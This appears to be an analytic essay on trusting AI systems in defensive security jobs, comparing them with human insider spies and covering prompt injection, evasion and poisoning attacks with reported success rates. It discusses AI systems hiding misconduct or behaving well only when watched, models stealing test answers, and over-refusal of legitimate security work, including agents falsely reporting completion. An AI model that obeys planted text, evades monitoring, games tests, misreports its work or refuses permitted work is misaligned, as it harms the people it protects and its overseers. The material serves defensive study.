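There don't seem to be any published rates of betrayal by role, so it is unclear whether security staff are more or less loyal than accountants or engineers. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, finds that some kinds of insider threat are now better understood but significant gaps remain.

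If the rough figure of 0.018% is anywhere near right, human guards' failure rate is well below the tolerable limit, which was 0.1% for a benefit of 10 and a harm of 10,000. Hiring people for dangerous protective jobs can therefore make sense even though a few of them do terrible damage. Showing from tests alone, with 95% confidence, that an AI fails less often than one in 5,500 would take about 16,500 trials without a failure, each equivalent to a whole career.

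*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) observes that insiders commit a large fraction of thefts from heavily guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, yet organisations often find it hard to understand the threat or protect against it. Insiders can account for that many thefts even when very few staff are dishonest. Suppose outsiders make 1,000 attempts on a company's vaults and the guards stop 999 of them, while one of its 5,000 employees steals from the vaults once. Insiders have then committed half the thefts, although 99.98% of the staff are honest.

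In that example, better locks would raise the insiders' share further. Similarly, if AI defenders patch most of the holes that outsiders use, a larger share of the remaining danger will come from those with legitimate access, including the defenders. This is no reason to refuse the patches, since total harm may still fall a long way, but the remaining risk will depend more on the defenders' alignment.

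The case studies listed in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) include attacks by Afghan forces on the allied troops working with them, and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the conclusion. If it is right, he got the anthrax through a job meant to protect people from it. An AI that ran the laboratory would also have access to anthrax, unlike one that only designed vaccines from research data.

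### Vetting

Institutions treat jobs like these as needing a lot of trust. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) advises employers to take extra care with system administrators and other privileged users. The CIA vetted Ames more closely than most employers vet a salesman. It gave him a polygraph in 1962, when he joined full-time as a clerk typist, and by 1991 it was repeating the test every five years. It also tested the woman he wanted to marry and interviewed five of her friends and associates.

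The FBI was an exception until 2001. The inspector general describes its security programme in that period as "based on trust". Hanssen never took a polygraph or filled in a detailed financial disclosure form, and he had one background reinvestigation in 25 years. After his arrest, the FBI added a polygraph to its five-yearly checks.

The vetting of security staff is good evidence against the general claim that protective work needs less trust. It is weaker evidence that protective work needs more, because vetting seems to depend on what a person can access rather than the purpose of their job. The CIA tested a typist because the typist handled secret documents, and it checked officers who recruited spies abroad much as it checked those who protected the agency from spies. Employers of human guards have, in effect, based the trust they require on features of the job, such as access.

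Strict vetting can also harm loyal staff. When FBI managers proposed random polygraphs after Ames's arrest, senior management refused, largely because the test would wrongly flag loyal employees. Suppose a polygraph flags 80% of spies and 5% of loyal agents. Among 11,000 agents, two of whom are spies, it would probably flag at least one of the spies, along with about 550 innocent agents. Each of those innocent agents might lose a promotion or a career during the investigation.

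### Comparing human and AI insiders

False alarms should be easier to handle with AI than with people. Developers can run a suspect model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, and can pause it for a month without damaging anyone's reputation. The FBI could not rerun the day in 1979 when Hanssen first walked into a Soviet trade office with a package. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reported in October that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it.

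Hanssen's record is a reason for caution about such results. He spied in only about nine of the 21 years between his first approach to the Soviets and his arrest. He broke off contact in December 1991 and told the inspector general he did so out of guilt. The inspector general was sceptical, because Hanssen stopped just as the Soviet Union fell and the FBI and CIA began a new joint hunt that Hanssen knew about. Anyone watching him for the next year would have seen no contact with Moscow. Today's models can often recognise a test, and a model that behaves well because it is being watched would produce the same clean record.

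Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, which no employer can do with a person. The polygraph was an attempt at this, but the CIA's examiner and the FBI read the same charts differently. Tools for examining models give far more detail than a polygraph, but their results also need interpretation, and developers are still working out how far to rely on them.

Fear of being caught helps keep human guards loyal. Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection very great, and Ames said he might not have started if he had known that a polygraph was due the next year. An AI has no salary, pension or family to lose. A developer could threaten to retrain or withdraw it, but it is unclear whether an AI would care, and one that did would have an extra reason to hide its misconduct. However, an AI also has no debts. Ames first approached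 the Soviets for $50,000 when he was worried about a divorce settlement and credit card bills. An AI's disloyalty would have to come from another source, most likely its training or an attacker's influence.

The same difference makes a disloyal AI harder to find. Investigators caught Ames largely through his money. A colleague noticed in 1989 that he was living beyond his means, and the CIA learned that he had bought a $540,000 house without a mortgage on a salary of less than $70,000. Even then, it took more than four years to arrest him. The FBI caught Hanssen after obtaining information that identified him as a Russian spy. An AI working for its own ends would leave no suspicious spending, and no foreign service would have files that could expose it. Investigators would have to rely on the record of its actions, which can at least be much more complete than any record of a person's.

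Copying matters most where institutions rely on one guard to check another. Cappelli and her colleagues recommend separating duties so that no employee can complete a dangerous task alone. If each of two guards independently has a one in 5,500 chance of being disloyal, the chance that both are disloyal is about one in 30 million. If both guards are copies of one AI, and the disloyalty comes from training, the chance is still one in 5,500.

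Human guards are not fully independent either. Martino, Martin and Goldberg conspired, and Martin joined Martino's company after the conspiracy had begun. But a person who tries to recruit an accomplice usually risks being reported. Copies of one model might act alike without communicating.

Using copies of one model does help once someone discovers a betrayal. In 1991 the CIA and FBI drew up a list of 198 employees who had known about the lost cases, and spent months interviewing them. If one model had done all that work, investigators would have known at once which model to examine, and one correction could have reached every copy. But the agencies would have had to stop using every copy in the meantime, which is hard for a firm with no other defence.

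The case files suggest a precaution that doesn't require knowing how loyal an AI is. A firm that uses one model to review logs, sort alerts and write incident reports will eventually give that model a report about its own behaviour, as MI6 gave Philby the report on Volkov. Such reports should go to people, or to a different developer's model, through a channel the first model cannot read. After Hanssen's arrest, the inspector general recommended a permanent FBI unit dedicated solely to determining whether spies had penetrated the bureau. A similar unit for AI would need access to the model's records and enough independence from the developer, which has commercial reasons to blame something other than its model.

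## Defensive AI as a target of manipulation

An AI can have no goals that its overseers don't share and still lack robustness, the ability to keep doing a job correctly while someone is trying to make it go wrong. Similarly, a loyal guard can open the door to a thief in a courier's uniform, and vetting for loyalty will not show whether the guard is easy to fool.

### Why defenders meet so much deception

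An AI that guards a network regularly reads text written to mislead it, while an AI that summarises company reports rarely does. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that security logs record text sent by strangers, such as the username typed in a login attempt or the address of a requested web page. An attacker with no access to the network can therefore choose some of the words the AI will read, because the attack itself puts them in the logs.

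Other defensive jobs have the same problem. A malware analyst, human or AI, has to open files that criminals wrote. An AI that watches another AI for misconduct reads mostly what the other AI produced.

An attacker can also gain a lot by deceiving a defensive AI. A fraudster who fools a clerk may get one payment, but an intruder who fools the system that checks every login at a hospital can reach everything it protects, and perhaps do the same at other hospitals that use the same model.

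### Four kinds of manipulation

The oldest kind is disguise, which security researchers call evasion. The attacker makes something harmful look harmless, and the defender lets it through.

An attacker can also corrupt the data a defender learns from, which is known as poisoning. Some security products learn what is normal on a network and raise an alarm at anything else. The spies who spent at least five years in the Bulgarian government's networks would have looked normal to a system that learned from the traffic there. An AI that keeps notes between tasks has a similar weakness, because it can write down a guess based on an attacker's text and later treat it as an established fact.

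In prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in material the AI has to read, and the AI follows it as if it came from the user. Language models are prone to this because they receive both their instructions and the material they examine as text.

An attacker can also trick a defensive AI into harming what it protects. Someone who cannot break into a payroll server might be able to make its traffic look like an intrusion, so that the AI disconnects it. Making the AI more suspicious could help it catch disguised attacks, but would also make it easier to trick in this way.

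### An antivirus product in 2019

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether programs were malicious. In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, announced that the network relied heavily on text inside a file. They could make malware look harmless by adding selected text to it, without changing what it did. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

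In Cylance's own tests, the concatenation bypass had a 50% success rate. The CERT Coordination Center, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, said in its public warning *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that an attacker would need little effort at that rate.

Cylance released a patch within three days of learning about the problem. The patch removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, but the CERT Coordination Center judged that attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining ones. The center advised customers to add other layers of detection and developers to keep using conventional rules alongside machine learning. No amount of testing on ordinary malware would have revealed the weakness, because it appeared only when somebody altered a file to exploit it.

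### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a piece of malware containing a message that told any AI reading it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The message failed on both models the researchers tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The program looked half-finished and may have been an experiment.

The attempts in 2026 were more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses spyware for Apple computers and links it, with high confidence, to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. The spyware carries 38 fake system messages about errors and failures, which seem meant to make an AI analyst abandon its work. The paper reports no tests of the messages on any AI. The security company Zscaler also lists prompt injection against AI scanners among the techniques of Hades, a wave of malware that spread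 through public software packages.

Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, relays a report of spyware that opens with text about nuclear and biological weapons. Developers train models to refuse such topics, so an AI scanner might stop reading before it reached the malicious code. The attacker is using the model's safety training against the people the model is protecting. Conventional detection rules still work on the file because they have no such refusals built in.

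Refusals also hinder genuine defenders. Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI, found that models refused fewer security requests when users' explanations that they had permission were removed. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The group had expected the opposite. Treating a claim of authority as a warning sign is sensible if the claim may be forged, but a model that does so will turn away some real security staff.

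These cases show that attackers think AI analysts are worth deceiving. They give little evidence of how often the deception works, because attackers don't publish their results.

### Controlled tests

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 malicious Windows programs, of which the model initially identified 35 as malicious. After the researchers added text to each program giving a false but coherent account of its purpose, Gemini called 30 of those 35 harmless. When the added text simply told the model to change its verdict, none of the 35 verdicts changed.

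Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did better with the false story. Neither called any program harmless, but GPT gave 25 of the 35 programs a verdict milder than "malicious", and Claude did so for 15. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 based on Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models might have given some of them a mild verdict even without the story. The alterations also hid ten of 39 programs from Windows Defender. It cannot interpret a story, so the changes presumably disturbed the patterns it looks for.

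Warning the model helped only partly. In a repeat of the experiment, Gemini called 29 of the 35 altered programs harmless. When the researchers told it to treat text inside a file as the attacker's own claims, it still called 15 of them harmless.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested whether planted text could make two AI models propose an unsafe action while they analysed a program. The models proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases with the text and never without it. They still made 15 unsafe proposals when the researcher presented the program's contents purely as data.

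The same study found a subtler failure, in which an AI may count one piece of text from a program as three independent pieces of evidence because three analysis tools each display it. In one test, a checking rule that counted such repeats separately accepted all 32 false claims based on them. A rule that traced each piece of evidence back to its origin accepted none of the false claims and kept all 32 true ones. The study also tested whether models would promote a doubtful note to an established fact. None attempted it, so how often models do this remains unknown.

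Pandey and Bhujang planted text in made-up security logs and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. They tested 48 combinations of planted text type, defence and task, each with 120 log entries that recorded attacks. Orders to ignore earlier instructions never led the model to label an attack harmless, but forged claims of authority did so for 68% of attacks when the model had no defences.

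Summaries were even easier to corrupt. When there were no defences, text that imitated the log's own formatting corrupted 96% of them. The corrupted summaries left the attack out or played it down, and hardly ever called it harmless outright. A supervisor skimming the summaries would be less likely to notice an omission or understatement.

Manipulating an AI agent that can take actions can do more than make it reach a wrong verdict. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports attacks on AI agents that examine other people's servers for weaknesses. The servers sent back replies containing hidden commands, and all 14 variants of the attack succeeded. In the worst case, the server's owner gained control of the tester's machine.

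### Results for the strongest defenders

The models in most of these experiments are weaker than those that now guard important software. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June to the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing, is much harder to hijack. In a test by Gray Swan, a security company, planted instructions had a 0.1% chance of succeeding after one attempt and a 4.8% chance after 100. Anthropic calls this the best result it has seen on that test.

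Other tests used attackers who refined their methods against the scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All three models could reason before acting.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0% (0 of 40) | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 7.03% (23 of 40) |
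| Operating a computer, 200 attempts | 0.43% (3 of 14) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 7.14% (7 of 14) |
| Using a web browser, 10 attempts | 5.9% (19 of 129) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |

These tests are harsher than real life in one way, since real attackers usually can't practise on the exact situation they will face. But they may also be milder, because none of them exposed the model to the malware and hostile traffic that a defender handles every day.

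Test results also go out of date. In April, Anthropic reported that browser attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview in one of 148 environments. Professional testers had developed those attacks against an older model, and Anthropic warned that the attacks might miss weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview. By June, Anthropic had a harder set of tests, in which attacks succeeded against the same model in 19 of 129 environments.

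### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt is not enough if attackers can keep trying. Suppose an AI resists 99.9% of attempts to manipulate it and faces 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that it falls for at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

An attacker with a simple program could send a defensive AI 1,000 manipulative requests in a few minutes. To keep the chance that at least one succeeds below 1%, the AI would need about a 99.999% chance of resisting each request, assuming the attempts are independent.

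A job with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 100 has a 10% limit on the chance of harm. If falling for one trick would cause the full harm, even a perfectly loyal AI with a 63% chance of being tricked is far over that limit.

Real attempts are not independent. Attacks on Mythos Preview operating a computer succeeded 0.43% of the time, so 200 independent attempts would have worked at least once in about 58% of scenarios. In the actual tests, they did so in only three of 14 scenarios (21%), and about 2% of attempts worked in those three. The model was therefore safer than its average in most scenarios and much less safe in a few. An attacker who found one of those few would need only about 35 attempts for an even chance of success.

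It is hard to prove that a defender is good enough, even when it blocks every attack in a test. Anthropic updated its safeguards after the browser results, and none of the attacks on Mythos 5 got past the new set. But the test allowed at most 1,290 attempts, too few to rule out a 0.2% success rate with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic had also seen these attacks before it built the safeguards, and real attackers will look for others.

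Overseers can reduce an attacker's chance of success by detecting failed attempts and permanently locking the attacker out. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and each failure has a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, the chance that the attacker succeeds before being locked out is at most about 9% (0.001/0.011), however many attempts they make. But overseers can't detect failed attempts when attackers practise on their own copy of the AI.

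### Whether a gullible AI is misaligned

Gemini seems to have been trying to do what its overseers intended when it accepted the false stories. Choi and colleagues observe that the model followed its instructions and reasoned methodically to the wrong conclusion. This was a failure of robustness, and a better-aligned Gemini would presumably have made the same mistake.

An AI that obeys a planted instruction is a harder case. The definition of alignment also covers behaviour under pressure, and an AI that works for whoever addressed it last is not reliably trying to do what its overseers intend. Under Pachocki's notion of value alignment, which includes acting reasonably in adversarial situations, this would be an alignment failure. It could also be described as a mistake about who is giving the orders, since the AI treats the attacker's words as its user's. The alignment failure is clearer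 if an attacker argues an AI out of its job, for example by persuading it that the hospital it guards deserves to lose its records.

Anthropic's system card covers resistance to planted instructions in one chapter and alignment in another. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were roughly comparable in the alignment tests, but attackers succeeded about 16 times as often against Opus 4.8 in the coding test. In the browser test, the two models did almost equally badly. A good alignment score therefore doesn't predict how well a model resists manipulation, and resistance on one task doesn't predict resistance on another.

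Anyone who says that defensive work needs weaker alignment should therefore specify which property can be weaker. Manipulation doesn't refute the claim that overseers can accept more doubt about a defensive AI's goals, although it adds to the risk of failure that they have to accept. But the claim that a defensive AI can be easier to fool is wrong for most security work, because attackers write much of what the AI reads.

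Robustness may even matter less in some offence-capable jobs. An AI that looks for a way into an ordinary company's software mostly reads code that nobody wrote to deceive it. But the agents in *Cybersecurity AI* were acting as attackers when the servers they examined attacked them. An AI that designs air filters, a defensive job, reads research papers and measurements that few people would gain by tampering with.

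Robustness to manipulation is easier to test than loyalty. A gullible AI has no reason to hide its gullibility, so overseers can hire skilled people to attack it and count how often the attacks succeed. The count is reliable for the attacks they tried, but a clever attacker will eventually use a new one.

### Whether a narrow job helps

A supporter of the claim can reply that defensive jobs are often narrow, and that a narrow job makes an AI harder to fool. A general assistant has to accept any document and carry out almost any request, whereas a defender that only sorts files never needs to follow instructions inside them. Its developers can restrict it to a few kinds of input and a few fixed answers.

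There is good evidence that restricting a model's actions or answers can make manipulation less effective. After Santos-Grueiro presented the programs' contents as data, a fixed rule outside the model blocked all 15 remaining unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 actions that the analyst had requested. The rule worked because it checked who had authorised an action instead of judging the text. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiments, the average success rate of planted text fell from 26.6% with no defences to 11.8% with defences that included making the model choose from fixed answers.

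But restricting a model to fixed answers doesn't stop it from choosing the wrong one. When Pandey and Bhujang only marked the log's contents as untrusted, forged claims of authority got 15% of attacks labelled harmless. When they also restricted the model to fixed answers, 33% were. Simple additions to a file fooled even Cylance's product, whose only job was to take in files and return verdicts.

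Narrowing a defender's job therefore lowers H in the formula, the damage it can do if fooled, more reliably than it lowers p, the chance that it is fooled. Narrowing its inputs can lower p too if that excludes what the attacker controls. Choi and colleagues suggest that a conventional program should check whether a file's claimed maker really signed it and give the AI the result. An attacker can write any story into a file but can't easily forge that result. Choi and colleagues did not test the idea, and it would not help with malware signed with a stolen key.

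Each restriction that narrows the AI's role also takes away some of the benefit B of using a general AI model. The reply works well for an AI that sorts files, but much less well for one that has to investigate an intrusion across a whole company and stop it. Wrong verdicts in either direction also do harm, since a defender that treats every doubtful file as malicious would block much legitimate work.

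When one system reads and another acts, developers can limit the first to passing on a verdict from a short list. An attacker could still corrupt the verdict but could not send the second system instructions. A written summary would give the second system more information, but it could include text planted by the attacker, and summaries were the easiest output to corrupt in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

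## Value judgments in detecting and answering threats

Even an AI that is loyal and hard to fool has to decide how sure it must be before it acts against a possible threat. People who see defence as a technical job tend to overlook that decision. They reason that an AI writing attack code works for somebody who has chosen a victim, a choice that may rest on contested values, while a defender only has to find intruders and keep them out, which nearly everyone wants. If that were right, a defender would need much less of what Pachocki calls value alignment.

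### How sure a defender has to be

Suppose an AI sees a login that may be hostile, and can either block it or let it through. Let q be the probability that the login is hostile, C1 the cost of blocking a harmless login (a false alarm), and C2 the cost of letting a hostile one through (a miss). Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − q) × C1, and the expected cost of letting the login through is q × C2. Blocking is cheaper when

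q × C2 > (1 − q) × C1

which rearranges to

q > C1/(C1 + C2)

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the AI should block any login with more than a 1% chance of being hostile. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general version of this rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. He points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

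The network's logs may help the AI estimate q, but they don't contain C1 or C2. Rudner made the same argument about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). People should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

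### When threats are rare

Suppose one event in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 99% of hostile events and 1% of harmless ones. In a million events, it would produce these results:

| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,098 flagged events, 99 are hostile, so a flagged event has about a 0.98% chance of being hostile. This is just under the 1% threshold, so the AI should let all the flagged events through. But if the overseers decide that a miss is 102 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 99 times, the threshold falls to 0.97% and the AI should block them all. The two choices are equally good when the ratio is exactly 101, and nobody can value a leak of medical records precisely enough to tell 99 from 102.

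Even a choice this close is a value judgment, because the losses fall on different people, though a supporter of the technical view could argue that it hardly matters. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 99, blocking the flagged events produces a total loss of 9,999, and letting them through produces 9,801. Blocking them denies access to 9,999 harmless users, while letting them through admits 99 intruders who harm their victims. Choosing which group bears the loss would be a value judgment even if the totals were equal.

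*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, by Axelsson, applies reasoning about medical tests to computer networks. It imagines a small site that records a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed attacks do, and expected staff to learn to ignore the alarms.

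An AI doesn't get tired of alarms, so it could investigate every one. If it ran a second test that was just as accurate as the first and independent of it, an event flagged by both would have about a 49.5% chance of being hostile. The AI should then block the event whether missing an attack is 99 or 102 times as bad as blocking a harmless event. With better evidence, people can therefore agree on what to do even if they disagree about how bad a miss is. But independent tests are hard to find, and at 49.5% people could still disagree about a harsher response, such as suspending an employee.

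### Whether people can keep the values to themselves

An AI could report only the probability and leave the decision to people. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, attribute this objection to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who thought that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with some criticism of Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Reporting a result often means simplifying it. For example, if an AI rounded to whole percentages, it would report 0.98% as 1%, and its overseers could no longer see which side of the threshold the event was on.

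*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives a stronger reply. Scientists risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify unclear data and interpret the results. Unless they find a better test, they can reduce false negatives only by accepting more false positives. The people who use the results usually don't see these choices, so they can't weigh the risks themselves.

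A defensive AI makes similar choices. It has to decide whether five failed logins are one suspicious event or five, and which of a million log entries to examine closely. Overseers can check its probabilities against what happened later, but to distinguish 0.98% from 1.02% they would need to know the truth about roughly 230,000 flagged events. An AI with slightly different priorities from its overseers, or a disloyal one, could push borderline cases over the threshold for a long time without anyone noticing.

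Overseers can also infer value judgments from what the AI does. Kaivanto and Steel show how to calculate the relative weight a threshold gives to misses and false alarms, if the error rates and the frequency of real threats are known. If an AI blocks events with a 0.98% chance of being hostile, it treats a miss as at least 101 times as bad as a false alarm. Overseers can dispute that ratio, but they can't infer the developer's motive from it, since the developer may have picked the threshold out of habit.

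### What counts as a threat

Somebody has to decide what counts as a threat before an AI can estimate the probability of one. For its general model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into categories much like those it used for Mythos Preview, and its filters aim to block penetration testing and exploit writing. The wording of a request doesn't show whether the user has permission for this work, so Anthropic expects to block such requests until it has better ways to limit access to trustworthy people.

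Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026 when it tried to analyse a break-in with leading commercial models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The work meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked it because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and did in hours what would usually take days.

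The intruders were OpenAI's own models. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that they were trying to steal the answers to a security test. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test, while the first models Hugging Face tried refused to help with its response. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for the security group Cisco Talos, writes that switching models delayed the response. Hugging Face mentions no delay in its own account and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

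Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the Scale AI study in which claims of permission made refusals more likely. They used 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 43.8% of requests to strengthen systems against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware.

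The researchers counted vague answers as refusals, and their figures may not apply to current models because the ones they tested are now old. The models refused none of the students' requests about logs, but Hugging Face could not get its log analysis done, presumably because its logs were full of real attack code. Campbell and colleagues also worry about AI agents that depend on such models. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent might give up and report that it had finished.

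In these cases everyone would agree on who the defender was if they knew the facts, but political cases are harder. The FBI tapped Martin Luther King's telephones in the 1960s in the name of national security, and a Senate committee condemned its campaign against him in 1976. If officials had defined a threat as anyone who could bring large crowds onto the streets, an accurate detector would have flagged King, and improving its accuracy would only have helped it find more such people.

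A firm can face a smaller version of the same dispute. An employee who copies files to show a regulator that the firm is breaking the law looks much like one who copies them for a competitor. The firm's managers may want the AI to stop both, but the regulator, and perhaps the customers, would want it to stop only the one helping a competitor.

### Whose losses count and who bears the false alarms

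Elkan's card-payment example includes only the bank's costs and gains. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. For a $1,000 payment, a false alarm therefore costs the bank $40, including the $20 it would have earned, and a miss costs $1,020. Refusing the payment is better for the bank when the probability of fraud is above 40/1,060, or 3.8%.

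Suppose the refusal makes the customer miss a flight and lose $200. If the bank counts that loss as its own, the threshold rises to 240/1,260, or 19%. The bank would refuse a payment with a 10% chance of fraud under the first calculation and approve it under the second, although the detector and the evidence are the same.

False alarms can also affect some people more than others. Suppose a firm's AI wrongly flags 1% of harmless logins overall, but the rate is 5% for the tenth of logins that come from abroad and 0.56% for the rest. Staff working abroad would receive half of all false alarms. A test that measured only the overall rate would not reveal this.

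The harm to people wrongly flagged can be severe. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without anyone reviewing the case. The state later re-examined the automated findings and overturned most of them, but by then it had taken wages and tax refunds from people who had done nothing wrong. The system was supposed to protect public money, but the harm from its false alarms fell on the people accused rather than on the agency.

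AI companies also decide who bears the burden of mistakes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless in order to catch more of the harmful ones. Anthropic calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Blocking requests with a 2% chance of being harmful means treating a miss as at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic accepted the extra false alarms so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available, but much of the burden falls on defenders with legitimate requests.

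In June, Anthropic and the US government had the same report of a failure in Fable 5's safeguards but disagreed about how serious it was. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards, and the government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. By Anthropic's account, the technique yielded only routine defensive work, and many weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone from 12 June until 1 July. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests.

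### How forceful a response may be

The threshold depends on both the threat and the response. Suppose a hostile login would cause 10,000 units of harm and each response below would stop it.

| Response | Cost if the login is harmless | Act if the chance of hostility exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a second proof of identity | 10 | 0.1% |
| Cut the connection | 50 | 0.5% |
| Lock the account for a day | 500 | 4.8% |
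| Suspend the employee for a month | 20,000 | 67% |

The table compares each response with doing nothing. On that comparison, a flagged event with a 0.98% chance of being hostile would justify cutting the connection but not locking the account. A harsher response also has to be better than a milder one. If asking for a second proof of identity would stop 95% of hostile logins, locking the account instead would prevent only another 500 units of harm from a hostile login, while doing 490 more units of harm to a harmless user. The AI should then lock the account only if the chance of hostility exceeds 49.5%.

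An AI whose only goal is to stop intruders would tend to choose the harshest response, because that is the most certain to work. To avoid this, it has to weigh the harm to people it might wrongly lock out, or follow rules written by someone who has.

### Who may appeal

When 99% of flagged events are harmless, most of the people affected have good grounds to appeal. Fable 5's default is fairly mild, since a blocked request goes to an older model and the user is notified. Anyone can still use Anthropic's general models to look for flaws in their own code or patch known ones, but Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt malware analysis and tests of whether an exploit works. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme, which Anthropic expanded to three levels of access in October.

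Some users find this process too slow and intrusive. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes how Claude found a flaw in the engineer's own product before the safeguards stopped the work. Seeking an exemption would have meant waiting several business days, handing over identity documents and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that even verified professionals complain that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. These complaints don't show how common the problems are.

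The checks on appeals are there because attackers would also use an easy appeal. A firm can make appeals faster by verifying people before they need help. It should also keep the AI that raised the alarm from deciding the appeal, for the same reason that reports about a model's conduct should not go to that model. People can appeal only if they know about the decision. In Michigan, many of the accused never saw the agency's questions about their claims because the agency had sent them to online accounts they no longer used.

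### Rules set in advance

The best defence of the technical view is that people can make all these judgments beforehand by defining the threats, deciding how bad each outcome would be, fixing the permitted responses and setting up an appeal process. The AI then only has to estimate probabilities honestly and apply the rules, so it doesn't need to agree with its overseers about values.

Preset responses work well for frequent, familiar events when the response can be reversed. A bank sees enough card payments to measure its detector's errors, and it can refund a customer or approve a payment on the second attempt. The study *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes preset responses for computer networks, because acting on every alarm is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the system useless.

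Rules can also leave discretion in one direction only. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of methods for bypassing its safeguards adds up four scores to set a minimum rating, which its staff may raise but not lower. A firm could instead set a maximum on the force its AI may use, letting the AI choose a milder response than the rules allow but never a harsher one. This would protect harmless users from an overzealous AI, but it would not stop a disloyal AI from treating a real intruder gently.

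New threats are harder to write rules for. Axelsson notes that a detector that looks for signatures of known attacks has difficulty with unfamiliar ones. A detector that flags anything unusual can catch unfamiliar attacks, but somebody then has to decide which unusual things are dangerous. Hugging Face wrote that its July intrusion, which AI agents ran from start to finish, was different from anything it had handled before.

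The right rule can also change while the AI's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical software flaw that became public in December 2021. Just before then, a trick that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

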